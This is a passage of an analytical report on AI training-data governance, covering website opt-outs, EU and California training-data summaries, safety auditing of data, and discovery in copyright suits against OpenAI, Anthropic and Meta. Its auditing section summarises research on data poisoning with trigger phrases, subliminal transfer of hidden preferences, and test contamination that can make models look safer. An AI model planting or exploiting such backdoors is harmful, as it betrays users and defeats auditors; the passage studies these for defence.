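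Opt-outs probably explain little of the larger gap. The two teams used different languages, filters and training methods, and about 40 percent of Apertus's text was in languages other than English. OLMo 2, another model with fully published data, scored 71.9 on the same exam with fewer than half as many weights as Apertus. To isolate the effect of opt-outs, someone would have to train a second Apertus with the deleted pages restored.

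### What small models can tell us about frontier ones

A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per weight per token. The last column compares the result with a frontier run of 10^26 operations.

| Model | Weights | Tokens | Operations | Share of a frontier run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues' pair | 1.5 billion | 100 billion | 9 × 10^20 | About 1/110,000 |
| Comma, longer run | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8 × 10^22 | About 1/1,200 |
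| Apertus, larger model | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | About 1/16 |

Small models are good at showing whether a change in the mix of text damages basic language skills, and here the evidence is reassuring. Removing the sites that had opted out by January 2025 hardly changed the range of topics in Fan and colleagues' collection, though it left somewhat less news and science and more personal blogs.

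Small models are a poor test of how much detailed knowledge a large model would lose by complying with opt-outs, because they have so little of it themselves. Fan and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions, with four options each, from New York Times articles. Their small model trained without restrictions got 28.9 percent right, and the one trained in compliance with opt-outs got 27.5 percent. Random guessing would get about 25 percent. GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model of 2024, got 89.8 percent.

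The main experiment also tested the mix of text rather than the amount. The filtered collection held about 4.5 trillion tokens, and each small model was trained on only 100 billion, so no model came close to running out of text. A frontier developer uses a far larger share of the good text that exists, and would have to replace the lost 8 percent with weaker pages, repeated ones, licensed archives or text written by another model.

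The experiments also don't cover the later stages of training, in which developers turn a model into an assistant or agent. Much of a frontier model's skill at programming and mathematics comes from practice on problems that software can check, which publishers can't block by opting out. So a frontier model might lose more specialised knowledge than the results from small models indicate, but hardly any of its ability to reason, though nobody has published a test at that scale.

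### Work that never reaches the web

These experiments all delete existing pages, so they can't measure the pages that people decide not to write. In the studies of stock photography that Peukert reviewed, contributors uploaded about a fifth less after platforms offered their pictures for AI training. A developer can't recover the missing pictures from a blog or an old archive, because they were never uploaded.

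The finding that a model could do without 1,158 newspapers has the same limit, because it depended on other sites having repeated their reporting. If the newspapers closed or put everything behind a paywall, those sites would soon have less to repeat. Models would first get worse at answering questions about recent events, and a test built on older facts would miss the decline.

### Old crawls and new entrants

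Opt-outs rarely affect copies already made. A company that copied a newspaper's archive in 2020 still has it, even if the newspaper's robots.txt file now blocks crawlers. European law may protect the older copy, since the Hamburg appeal court judged LAION by what software could read at the time of the download. An owner could reply that each new training run makes new copies, which a current opt-out should cover, but the directive doesn't settle the point.

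Old crawls give established developers less of an advantage than one might expect, because newcomers can get them too. Common Crawl gives away its archive, including pages from sites that have since refused its crawler. For public text written before about 2023, a start-up can start with much the same material as OpenAI. It lacks the data older companies collected themselves and everything published since by owners who restrict crawling.

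Companies that publishers depend on keep more access to new pages. In mid-2025, Google's search crawler collected about 14 pages for each reader it sent to a website, compared with 1,700 for OpenAI's crawler and 73,000 for Anthropic's, according to Cloudflare figures in *Towards an Agent-First Web*. Few publishers can risk blocking Google, and almost seven times as many sites blocked AI crawlers as blocked traditional search crawlers such as Google's. Sites can refuse to let Google train Gemini on their pages and still appear in its search results, but they rely on Google to honour the request. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found news sites that blocked all the popular AI crawlers except one, whose owner had bought a licence.

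Newcomers have one advantage under robots.txt, because most notices name particular crawlers. Between 20 and 42 percent of the notices in Lawenda's five countries name only one company's crawlers. A start-up's unknown crawler can visit such a site without disobeying its notice. Network-level blocks remove that advantage, because they can turn away any bot that hasn't identified itself and been approved.

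Tolls would hurt a newcomer more than notices do. At 1,000 tokens a page, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens takes 15 billion pages. If a tenth of those pages cost one cent each, the developer would pay $15 million. That is about a tenth of the cost of a $140 million training run, and any developer who could pay for the run could afford it. At ten cents a page, the toll would be $150 million, more than the computing for the run. An established developer with an old crawl would pay only for new pages.

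Developers that honor opt-outs are at the greatest disadvantage, whether they are new or established. The Apertus team deleted 8 percent of its English text to comply with opt-outs, including pages whose owners had not objected when Common Crawl collected them. A rival that ignored the same opt-outs would keep all of that text, and a website owner would be unlikely to find out unless the rival published its data.

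## Whether records of training data help safety auditors

Frontier developers keep their training data private, but the European Union and California now make them publish summaries of it, mainly to help copyright owners, consumers and others whose rights are at stake. Safety auditors, who check whether a model is dangerous and whether its developer's precautions work, have different reasons to look at the data. A good record of where the data came from might serve both groups.

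### What an auditor would look for

An auditor might start by checking that the developer removed hazardous material, such as papers on making a virus spread more easily. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing it works in *Deep Ignorance*. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents about biological threats and a classifier to judge the flagged ones, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the remaining text. These models did much worse on questions about biological threats than models trained on unfiltered text, and no worse on unrelated tests. Further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats largely failed to teach them the missing knowledge.

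In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model was about as weak on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

An auditor checking such a filter would want the list of terms, the classifier and a count of what they removed, and would also want to search the remaining text for known hazardous papers. Even a perfect filter wouldn't prove the model safe, because O'Brien and colleagues' models, trained on filtered data, could still use dangerous information in the prompt.

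The auditor would also look for poisoning, in which an attacker plants text that teaches a model a hidden behaviour. Souly and colleagues (2025) planted documents that taught models to produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough for every size of model they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A real attacker might teach a model to write insecure code instead. To find such documents, the auditor needs the text, web address and date of each page. These records might show that hundreds of pages with the same odd phrase had appeared within a week.

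Overlap between training data and test questions matters because a model may remember the answers. Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote over a thousand new school maths problems to match a popular test, and some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new ones. In safety testing, memorising a virology exam can make a model look more dangerous than it is, while memorising the approved answers to an honesty test can make it look safer.

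When a model behaves badly, an auditor also wants to find the data that caused it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. Another model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too, though the lists never mentioned them. The effect did not appear when the two models came from different base models. An auditor could not detect the preference by reading the numbers, so she would need to know which model had written them.

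### What the EU asks developers to publish

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form that developers must fill in under the AI Act. The form covers every stage of training and all kinds of data, copyrighted or not. It doesn't cover documents a chatbot looks up while answering, unless the model also learns from them. Developers who give their models away must publish a summary too.

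To protect trade secrets, the Commission asks developers for less detail about some sources than others. It asks for the least about licensed data, since the owners already know about the deals. Developers never have to list individual works or disclose how they mixed their sources.

Those exemptions leave an auditor with little information about some of the data she might care about most. A developer that trained a model entirely on licensed virology journals could describe the content as scientific text, tick a box for licensed text and never name a journal.

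The question on the form that comes closest to safety is about removing illegal content, chiefly child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised copies. Published virology papers are usually legal, and the Commission says the question doesn't cover selecting data, for instance to make a model more capable. A developer that removed virology papers to make its model less capable would therefore probably not have to report the removal.

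### What OpenAI and Anthropic published

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, follow the Commission's form. The table compares their answers on the main fields.

| Field | What the Commission asks for | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | One of three size bands | Over 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
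| Public datasets | Names of the large ones, a description of the rest | Names Common Crawl | Names Common Crawl, mentions others on GitHub and Hugging Face |
| Licensed data | Yes or no, and the type of media | "Other", with a note about partnerships | Yes, text and images |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a description | No names | No names |
| Crawled websites | Crawlers, dates and the top 10% of domains by size of content | GPTBot, kinds of site only | ClaudeBot, kinds of site only |
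| User data | Whether used, and from which products | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex | Yes, including chats and coding sessions that users agreed to share |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that wrote it, if on the market | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and unnamed specialised models | Kinds of model only |
| Other sources | A description | Work by professionals and vendors | Physical texts it acquired |
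| Illegal content | A general description of removal measures | Measures that "may include" keyword rules and classifiers | Filtering, scoring, moderation and blocking |

OpenAI comes closest to addressing an auditor's first concern when it says that it filtered the text "for quality and safety". It doesn't explain what the safety filter removes, so a reader can't tell whether the filter removes instructions for making weapons or only pornography.

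Neither company lists the websites it crawled. OpenAI mentions categories such as document-sharing services and "region-specific portals", while Anthropic mentions maths sites and top-level domains such as .com and .org. OpenAI also says its crawling began in about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. The crawled data presumably includes pages that someone else collected, although the form has a separate section for third-party datasets.

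OpenAI's answer on synthetic data is more useful. An auditor who found the same strange behaviour in GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra would know that one had generated some of the other's training data. She would still have to show that this data caused the behaviour, which could also have come from OpenAI's unnamed specialised models. Anthropic answered that speech, language and vision models supplied the data, which gives her almost nothing to investigate.

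The size bands are also of little use for comparing models. In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard looked at an 11-entry snapshot of the published summaries and found that xAI's Grok 4.5 fell into the same band as an open model with only three billion weights, because the top band has no upper limit.

### Grades and enforcement

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) devised a way to grade the summaries. They broke the Commission's form into 242 checks, scored each as met, partly met or unmet, and gave more weight to the important ones. They turned the averages into letter grades for transparency and usefulness.

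In January 2026, reviewers found no training data summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. Of the five documents they graded, the one for Apertus, the Swiss model that respected opt-outs, scored highest, with about 93 percent for transparency and 97 percent for usefulness. A document for Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33 and 25 percent, though Microsoft may not have intended it as a summary.

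The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On August 24 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises developers, sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers whose models pose a systemic risk, the Act's term for dangers on a large scale, got extra questions about their safety duties.

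Enforcement seems to have produced more summaries but not much more detail. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, found that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, and that xAI had said nothing about child sexual abuse material in its answer on illegal content. The Lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries, and another 46 models are apparently missing one. GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and Claude Opus 5 got a C. Both got a D+ for usefulness.

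An auditor shouldn't treat a high grade as a sign of safety, or even of much disclosure. Bria 3.2, an image model trained only on licensed data, scored nearly 95 percent for usefulness in the January assessment. As Blankvoort and colleagues point out, the form requires relatively little disclosure about licensed data. Bria's developer could complete it well without telling an auditor what the training images contained.

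The Lab's complaint about Common Crawl is more relevant to safety. Most developers name the archive but not which of its dated releases they used. If OpenAI named the releases, outsiders could search them for a poisoned page or a test question without seeing any of OpenAI's own files. They wouldn't know whether OpenAI had filtered out what they found, but they could tell OpenAI what to look for.

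### California's AB 2013

California's training data law, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers generative AI systems released or substantially changed since the start of 2022 and offered to the public in the state. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets. The statute lists twelve subjects for it, which fall into four groups:

- where the datasets came from, who owns them, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
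- how many data points they contain, in general ranges, and of what types;
- whether they include works protected by copyright, trademark or patent, personal information or aggregate data about consumers;
- how the data serve the system's purpose, whether the developer cleaned or changed them and why, when it collected and first used them, and whether it used synthetic data.

The question about cleaning could help an auditor more than the EU's question about illegal content. A developer that removed hazardous but legal papers would have to disclose that it had modified the dataset and why. But it could answer in a sentence, without describing the filter or how well it worked.

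AB 2013 exempts systems built only for security or for operating aircraft, as well as national security and defence systems that only federal bodies can use. An auditor worried about cyberattacks or weapons might particularly want to see the training data for some of these systems. The exemptions don't cover a general-purpose chatbot that an army also uses.

California's training data disclosure law has no express exemption for trade secrets. xAI has sued to block it, arguing that the law unconstitutionally takes its trade secrets and forces it to speak. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that a district court refused to suspend the law, and that the state told the appeals court the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18, 2026. It had published no decision ten days later, according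 to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

xAI may have a stronger case against a detailed list of sources than against a vague paragraph. If courts allow only the vague paragraph, the law will survive but tell auditors very little. Kochetkov also doubts that laws like AB 2013 will last, because of the federal campaign against state AI rules.

### Bills that would list individual works

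Several American bills would require more detail. The Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act, which Representative Adam Schiff introduced in 2024, would have made developers send the Copyright Office a notice identifying the copyrighted works in their training data. Penalties would have started at $5,000, with no maximum. Congress did not pass the bill. Kochetkov criticises its vague wording and objects that it gave copyright owners no right to refuse.

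The TRAIN Act, a 2025 Senate bill, takes a narrower approach. It would let a copyright owner who believed in good faith that a developer had used her work get a subpoena for the relevant records. California's AB 412 would have made developers document the copyrighted material they used and give owners a way to ask about it, but Kyrychenko and colleagues report that it did not pass.

A list of the copyrighted works in a model's training data would help a safety auditor more than either existing summary. Most scientific papers are under copyright, so an auditor could check the list for a particular paper on a dangerous virus. But works by US government employees generally have no copyright, so the list could leave out a declassified army report on spreading anthrax. It would also include millions of works that are irrelevant to safety, such as cookery blogs.

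### What auditors get from the two summaries

The table sets an auditor's needs against the two laws' requirements. It assumes that developers answer fully, which the grades suggest they often don't.

| What an auditor wants | EU summary | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the main public datasets | Supplied | Supplied in part, as sources or owners |
| Proof that the developer removed hazardous but legal text | Omitted | Too coarse: whether it cleaned the data, and why |
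| Pages that might contain poison | Too coarse: only the largest crawled domains | Too coarse: datasets, not pages |
| Whether a test could have leaked into the data | Too coarse: a final collection date, but no searchable text | Too coarse: collection periods |
| Models that wrote synthetic data | Supplied for models on the market, too coarse for others | Too coarse: whether the developer used synthetic data |
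| Data used at each stage of training | Omitted | Too coarse: when each dataset was first used |
| The text itself, or a way to search it | Omitted | Omitted |

The final collection date helps auditors a little. If a developer stopped collecting data in July, an auditor can write new questions in August and know that the model hasn't seen them. The model still might have seen similar ones, and the date doesn't help with a test published years earlier. A developer that keeps training its model on new data would also have to update the date. The Commission asks for an update every six months, or sooner after an important change.

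### The argument for sharing one record

Supporters of a shared record can point out that copyright and safety checks require much of the same record-keeping. To tell a novelist whether it used her book, a developer must know where each document came from and whether it remained after filtering. An auditor tracing a poisoned page needs the same information.

The Apertus researchers could apply new opt-outs to old crawls because their records linked each page to its website. A developer with similar records could delete every page from a site that was found to be planting poisoned data, and retrain the model if necessary. A developer that had kept only the text would have to search for those pages by their wording.

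Beyond copyright, the European Commission hopes the summary will help researchers assess "the potential risks and harms associated with the data used". A question about removing hazardous material would fit that aim and add only a few lines to the form.

The trade secret problem is easier to solve if the details go to a regulator instead of the public. The AI Act already requires developers to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. The documentation must explain where the training data came from and how the developer selected and filtered it. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential. Confidentiality is also safer because a published list of the most hazardous papers would help attackers find them. The Act exempts developers of many freely released models from this requirement, but not if the models pose a systemic risk.

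In Britain, a private member's bill that Lord Holmes of Richmond reintroduced in March 2025 would go further. Organisations that train AI would have to give a new AI Authority a record of all the third-party data and intellectual property they used. Developers would also have to let accredited outside auditors examine them. According to Kochetkov, the reports would include assurances about consent and copyright, so the same reporting duty could help both copyright owners and safety auditors.

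Developers can misdescribe their filters even in confidential records, and the AI Office still has to trust what they write. Kyrychenko and colleagues list finding problematic data without full access to the dataset as an unsolved technical question. The August requests show that the AI Office will ask questions before anyone reports a problem, and the office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. An engineer who knew that a hazard filter had never run could report it there. But if nobody reports a false description, an official who reads it would probably believe it.

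### The argument that these duties miss the danger

Critics have good reason to doubt that a form designed for copyright owners can reveal much about danger. The form focuses mostly on the largest sources, which suits owners whose works developers copied in bulk, but even a very small amount of text can be dangerous.

Suppose a developer uses 10 trillion tokens from public text datasets. The Commission requires it to name only those that make up more than 3 percent of the total, so a dataset of nearly 300 billion tokens could go unnamed. That is roughly 700,000 times the size of the 250 poisoned documents in the largest of Souly and colleagues' models, which came to about 420,000 tokens. An attacker could also stay off the list of crawled domains by spreading poisoned pages across many small sites.

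Knowing who owns a document also does little to help an auditor judge what a model could learn from it. A developer might spend months finding out who owns millions of harmless photographs and never check its public-domain texts for instructions on making nerve agents. The AI Act separately requires developers of the most advanced models to address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). A critic could reasonably prefer officials to spend their time on that requirement.

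Copyright owners don't think the summaries serve them well either. In *AI* (2025), the European Federation of Journalists accused the Commission of giving in to large technology companies when it published the form. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* explains that an owner still has to prove in a national court that a developer used her work. It also warns that disclosure may expose developers to legal risk, which gives them a reason to be vague.

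The claim that the summaries burden small developers has less support so far. The best grades went mostly to small or public projects, including Apertus and the French company Pleias. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, a Tech Policy Press article by the researchers who assigned the grades, argues that well-funded laboratories should be able to do as well. The Commission also lets small and medium-sized companies list only the top 5 percent of their crawled domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

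These projects may not be typical, however. Apertus and Pleias build models from openly documented data, so they already had most of the information the Commission requested. A start-up that bought its data from several brokers might find the form much harder to complete. The Apertus team told Blankvoort and colleagues that their grading method could help small developers fill in the form, which suggests some need help.

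A duty to list every work would be much more burdensome, because a dataset can contain billions of pages whose copyright owners are hard to identify. A large company could pay people to spend years trying to identify them. Recording each page's address and collection date would be far cheaper for a small company, and would help an auditor more than a guess about who owned the page.

On the evidence so far, the critics are right about the current summaries, but their argument doesn't refute the case for a shared record. Developers could record most of what the summaries leave out, such as crawl releases and hazard filters, without settling who owns anything.

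### Governing frontier AI through its data

Some researchers would regulate training data because of its danger, whoever owns it. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, make five main proposals:

1. People who produce sensitive data would insert canary tokens, unique strings that appear nowhere else. If a model can complete the string, it has probably trained on the data.
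2. Developers would filter malicious content out of their datasets.
3. Developers and data vendors would report their datasets to the authorities.
4. Companies would protect valuable datasets, and the programs that generate them, from theft.
5. Vendors would check who their customers are before selling to them.

Under these rules, a company selling experimental results on dangerous viruses would have to find out why a buyer wanted them, whereas copyright law would let it sell them to anyone who paid. The reports to the authorities could cover government documents and synthetic datasets as well as novels.

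An auditor would still need to know whether a developer had reported all its data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) suggests a way to check. The developer gives a verifier its training data, its code and copies of the model saved at intervals during training. For a few of these intervals, the verifier repeats the training from one saved copy and checks whether the result closely matches the next. If the developer used different data in that interval from what it reported, the two should differ.

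Rerunning 1 percent of a $140 million training run would cost about $1.4 million. A regulator could afford that for a few frontier models, and the developer could provide a secure room so that no data left the building. But the rerun would not reveal 250 poisoned documents that entered the data before the developer made its record, because it would include them too. The auditor would still have to search the text to find them.

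Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that data is hard to control, because people can copy it easily and models can increasingly generate it. A government that restricted a virology dataset could not recall copies already on other people's computers. Filtering can also remove knowledge that helps doctors and vaccine researchers. A developer might keep a separate model for them, trained on the papers that were filtered out, but would then have to control who could use it.

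## What copyright lawsuits reveal and what they lead developers to hide

A developer decides how much detail to put in a public summary of its training data, but it has less choice in a US lawsuit, where each side must hand over evidence at a stage called discovery. Copyright owners have used discovery to get internal messages, datasets that a developer had deleted, and millions of users' chats. But a developer that expects a lawsuit has a reason to keep fewer records and publish less.

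### How discovery works

Lawyers usually start with written requests for documents. In February 2024, The New York Times asked OpenAI for a "complete listing of every data sample" in its training datasets, and OpenAI had to respond or object. Lawyers can also question employees under oath. A company must choose a witness to speak for it on topics the other side lists, and prepare that witness to answer.

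If the two sides disagree, a judge decides whether the evidence is relevant and worth the trouble of producing. A company that disobeys may have to pay the other side's legal costs. The judge can also bar the company from using some of its own evidence, or tell the jury that the company destroyed records.

Outside evaluators, who test AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, have none of these powers. Regulators such as the EU's AI Office can demand documents, but evaluators usually see only what the developer agrees to show them.

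Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles discovery disputes in the New York litigation against OpenAI. Judge Stein, who will rule on fair use, can overturn her orders only if they are clearly wrong or contrary to law. In March 2026 Wang found that OpenAI's chosen witness "was not sufficiently or properly prepared", as the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported in *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). The publishers' lawyers questioned him again in April. Wang also ordered OpenAI to hand over parts of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

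### Pirated books and what staff said about them

Judge Alsup had access to internal Anthropic documents when he ruled on the company's pirated library. He quoted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on avoiding the "legal/practice/business slog" of getting books lawfully. He noted that the company later became, for legal reasons, "not so gung ho" about training on pirated copies.

The copyright case against Meta made internal company messages public in January 2025. One engineer had written that downloading pirated files on a company laptop "doesn't feel right". According to a memo, Meta's AI team could use Library Genesis (LibGen), a large shadow library, after an "escalation to MZ", apparently the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The plaintiffs' lawyers chose which messages to quote. Despite these messages, Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta on training.

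In 2020, OpenAI listed two collections called Books1 and Books2 among GPT-3's training data without saying where the books came from. According to *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2026), an employee had downloaded them from LibGen in 2018. OpenAI trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on both datasets and deleted them in mid-2022. Class Plaintiffs (2025), the authors suing OpenAI, allege that staff called the datasets "LibGen1" and "LibGen2" and that OpenAI has never deleted any other training dataset. Neither allegation appears in Stein's ruling.

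### Why OpenAI deleted the datasets

OpenAI has changed its account of the deletion. In March 2024 its lawyers wrote that the company had deleted the datasets "due to their non-use". In January 2025 an OpenAI lawyer testified that legal counsel had been involved in the decision. That June the company withdrew its earlier explanation, and in July it said it believed there were no reasons it could disclose, citing attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential.

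Wang ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had lost this protection, partly by giving "non-use" as a reason and then taking it back. Stein overturned her ruling in February 2026, reasoning that "non-use" was never legal advice, so mentioning it disclosed nothing confidential. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026) reports that he had told OpenAI at a hearing that "it's not a good look" to waver. Both judges rejected the authors' claim that OpenAI had used its lawyers to further a crime.

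OpenAI kept the messages private but had to give up arguing that it believed its copying was lawful. Statutory damages can be as low as $200 a work if the defendant proves good faith, and as high as $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. OpenAI can still deny that any infringement was wilful, as long as it doesn't rely on what its employees thought the law allowed.

The company later recovered versions of both datasets and gave them to the authors, who say these versions are incomplete. The authors can therefore examine at least some of the books, but not the legal advice about deleting them.

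### Inspecting training data in a guarded room

OpenAI told Wang in September 2024 that it had no efficient way to search its training data. It offered to let the publishers' lawyers and experts search the data themselves on laptops in a single room in San Francisco. Wang described the arrangement as "very, very tightly controlled".

The Times and the other publishers, who call themselves the News Plaintiffs (2026) in court, say that there were nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They say OpenAI's engineers later erased the publishers' programs and search results from one machine. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it had already searched for their articles with tools from an internal project called Giraffe. They say OpenAI's witness admitted this in April, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that most of his testimony is blacked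 out in the public documents.

OpenAI replied that the publishers wanted to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). OpenAI also said it had spent millions of dollars on discovery. The allegation, if true, also matters to safety auditors, because a developer that can search its training data for newspaper articles could probably search it for hazardous papers or leaked test questions.

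### The 20 million ChatGPT conversations

In May 2024 the publishers also asked for chat logs related to their content, to learn how often ChatGPT repeats their articles to users. OpenAI answered that it compresses old logs and can't search them without decompressing them, so the two sides would need to agree on a sample.

A year later the publishers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, and finally accepted the 20 million that OpenAI offered. The sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business and university accounts, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

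In October 2025 the publishers demanded the whole sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI (2025) argued that it should search the sample and hand over only the conversations related to the plaintiffs' works. The publishers estimated that these made up 0.001 to 0.006 percent of ChatGPT conversations, which would be about 200 to 1,200 of the sample. For the rest, OpenAI proposed using software to sort conversations by type, so the lawyers could see how people used ChatGPT without reading what they wrote.

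On November 7, 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million records. She cited the music publishers' case against Anthropic, in which a court had required the company to produce five million. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, pointing out that Anthropic had volunteered its sample. In a letter to Wang, the News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy objection "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence.

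She refused on December 3. In her view, conversations that repeated articles were relevant to the publishers' claims, and the others to OpenAI's defence. If nearly everyone used ChatGPT for recipes and code, for example, OpenAI could argue that the chatbot rarely replaced a newspaper. The next day she told OpenAI to give the same logs to the authors.

Wang relied on three safeguards, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026): the sample was a tiny part of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited what the plaintiffs could do with the evidence. Stein upheld her orders on January 5, 2026, finding that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

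These safeguards don't always make the conversations anonymous. OpenAI's software removes names, contact details and identifying numbers, but leaves the rest of the text. If a woman describes her immigration case, her employer's business and her divorce in one conversation, a reader who knows her might recognise her. The users were not parties to the case and had no chance to object. OpenAI also complained that Wang had let the Times keep its own staff's chats private.

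An earlier order had affected far more people. In May 2025 Wang told OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had chosen to erase. This requirement applied to new chats until late September. The publishers allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs anyway and had to replace more than a million of the conversations chosen for the sample. They say it replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error.

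The publishers then complained that OpenAI had removed too much from the logs it produced, and they quote Wang as calling the result "unusable". In March 2026 she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, created before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text.

OpenAI says its expert found 24 cases of word-for-word copying in the 20 million conversations, according to PayAuthors. At that rate, ten billion conversations would contain about 12,000. The expert's count excludes close paraphrases and summaries. The publishers have asked the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample, arguing that it contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched articles from the web.

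If OpenAI's count is right, its users lost a lot of privacy for very little evidence of copying. OpenAI's narrower plan would have found any copied passages while exposing far fewer people's conversations. But it would have been a worse test of OpenAI's claims about ordinary use, because the publishers would have had to rely on software to sort conversations they couldn't read.

### What the public doesn't see

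Safety evaluators outside the case can't read most of this evidence. The protective order covers what the two sides exchange, and the parties file many of their arguments under seal. The public can read only a redacted version of the publishers' 76-page main brief against summary judgment, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). OpenAI's brief opposing the publishers is also public only in redacted form.

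Judges can refuse such secrecy. Chhabria rejected Meta's request to keep documents about LibGen sealed because he thought the company wanted to avoid "negative publicity" rather than protect information that competitors could use. His ruling made public the messages about the company laptop and "MZ".

Even an evaluator with full access to the discovery material would find mostly answers to copyright questions. A novelist's lawyer wants to know whether her client's book was in the training data. She has no reason to ask about virology papers or poisoned web pages, and the developer could object that such questions are irrelevant to her claim. Discovery may still produce evidence about safety by accident, since a company's internal messages can cover many subjects.

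Discovery is also too slow to inform a decision about releasing a model. The Authors Guild and the Times sued OpenAI in 2023, and fair use was still undecided in November 2026, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). The publishers count at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings over the evidence they say OpenAI withheld. Stein described the LibGen books in a ruling eight years after the employee had downloaded them, and OpenAI had released many newer models by then.

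A settlement can end discovery. Anthropic's settlement with authors cancelled a trial at which witnesses would have testified publicly about its pirated library. The deal was good for authors who wanted payment, but it removed outsiders' best chance to learn more about how the company had collected and used the books.

### How liability can discourage records

A developer that names its sources makes a copyright owner's case easier. In February 2023, Meta's paper on its first Llama model listed the main parts of the training data, including the Books3 dataset. A group of book authors cited that disclosure when they sued Meta in July. Eleven days later, Meta released Llama 2 and said only that it had used a new mix of publicly available data. Meta may have decided on that change before the lawsuit, but any company could see that the first paper's disclosure had been used against Meta in court.

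Lawsuits may also affect whether developers keep data. *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v. OpenAI again* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) described the choice as "Damned if you do, damned if you don't." Alsup had faulted Anthropic for keeping pirated books permanently, while Wang thought OpenAI's deletion of its books could be evidence of wilful infringement. Stein has since set aside Wang's order on the deletion, but a court could still consider why a company deleted its data.

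A developer could avoid part of this dilemma by deleting the books and keeping a list of their titles and sources. That list would help an auditor, but copyright owners would ask for it first, so a cautious company might prefer to keep neither the books nor the list. It might also discuss the deletion mainly with its lawyers, because privilege protects legal advice, though not the underlying facts.

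Once a company is in court, it has to preserve relevant evidence, and a judge can punish it for deleting records. Developers therefore have the most legal reason to delete records early, when nobody outside the company is likely to notice. OpenAI deleted Books1 and Books2 before anyone had sued it over them.

Good records can also help a defendant. OpenAI argues that it used a blocklist to filter out the publishers' websites and did not bypass their paywalls, and it needs evidence for both claims. Anthropic presumably needed records to tell the court that it had kept its pirated collections out of its commercial models. Lawsuits may therefore lead developers to keep records that help their defence, even if they publish none of them.

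### What the Transparency Index shows

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 measures of openness. Twenty of these concern training data, such as whether a company names its five largest sources of licensed data. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about.

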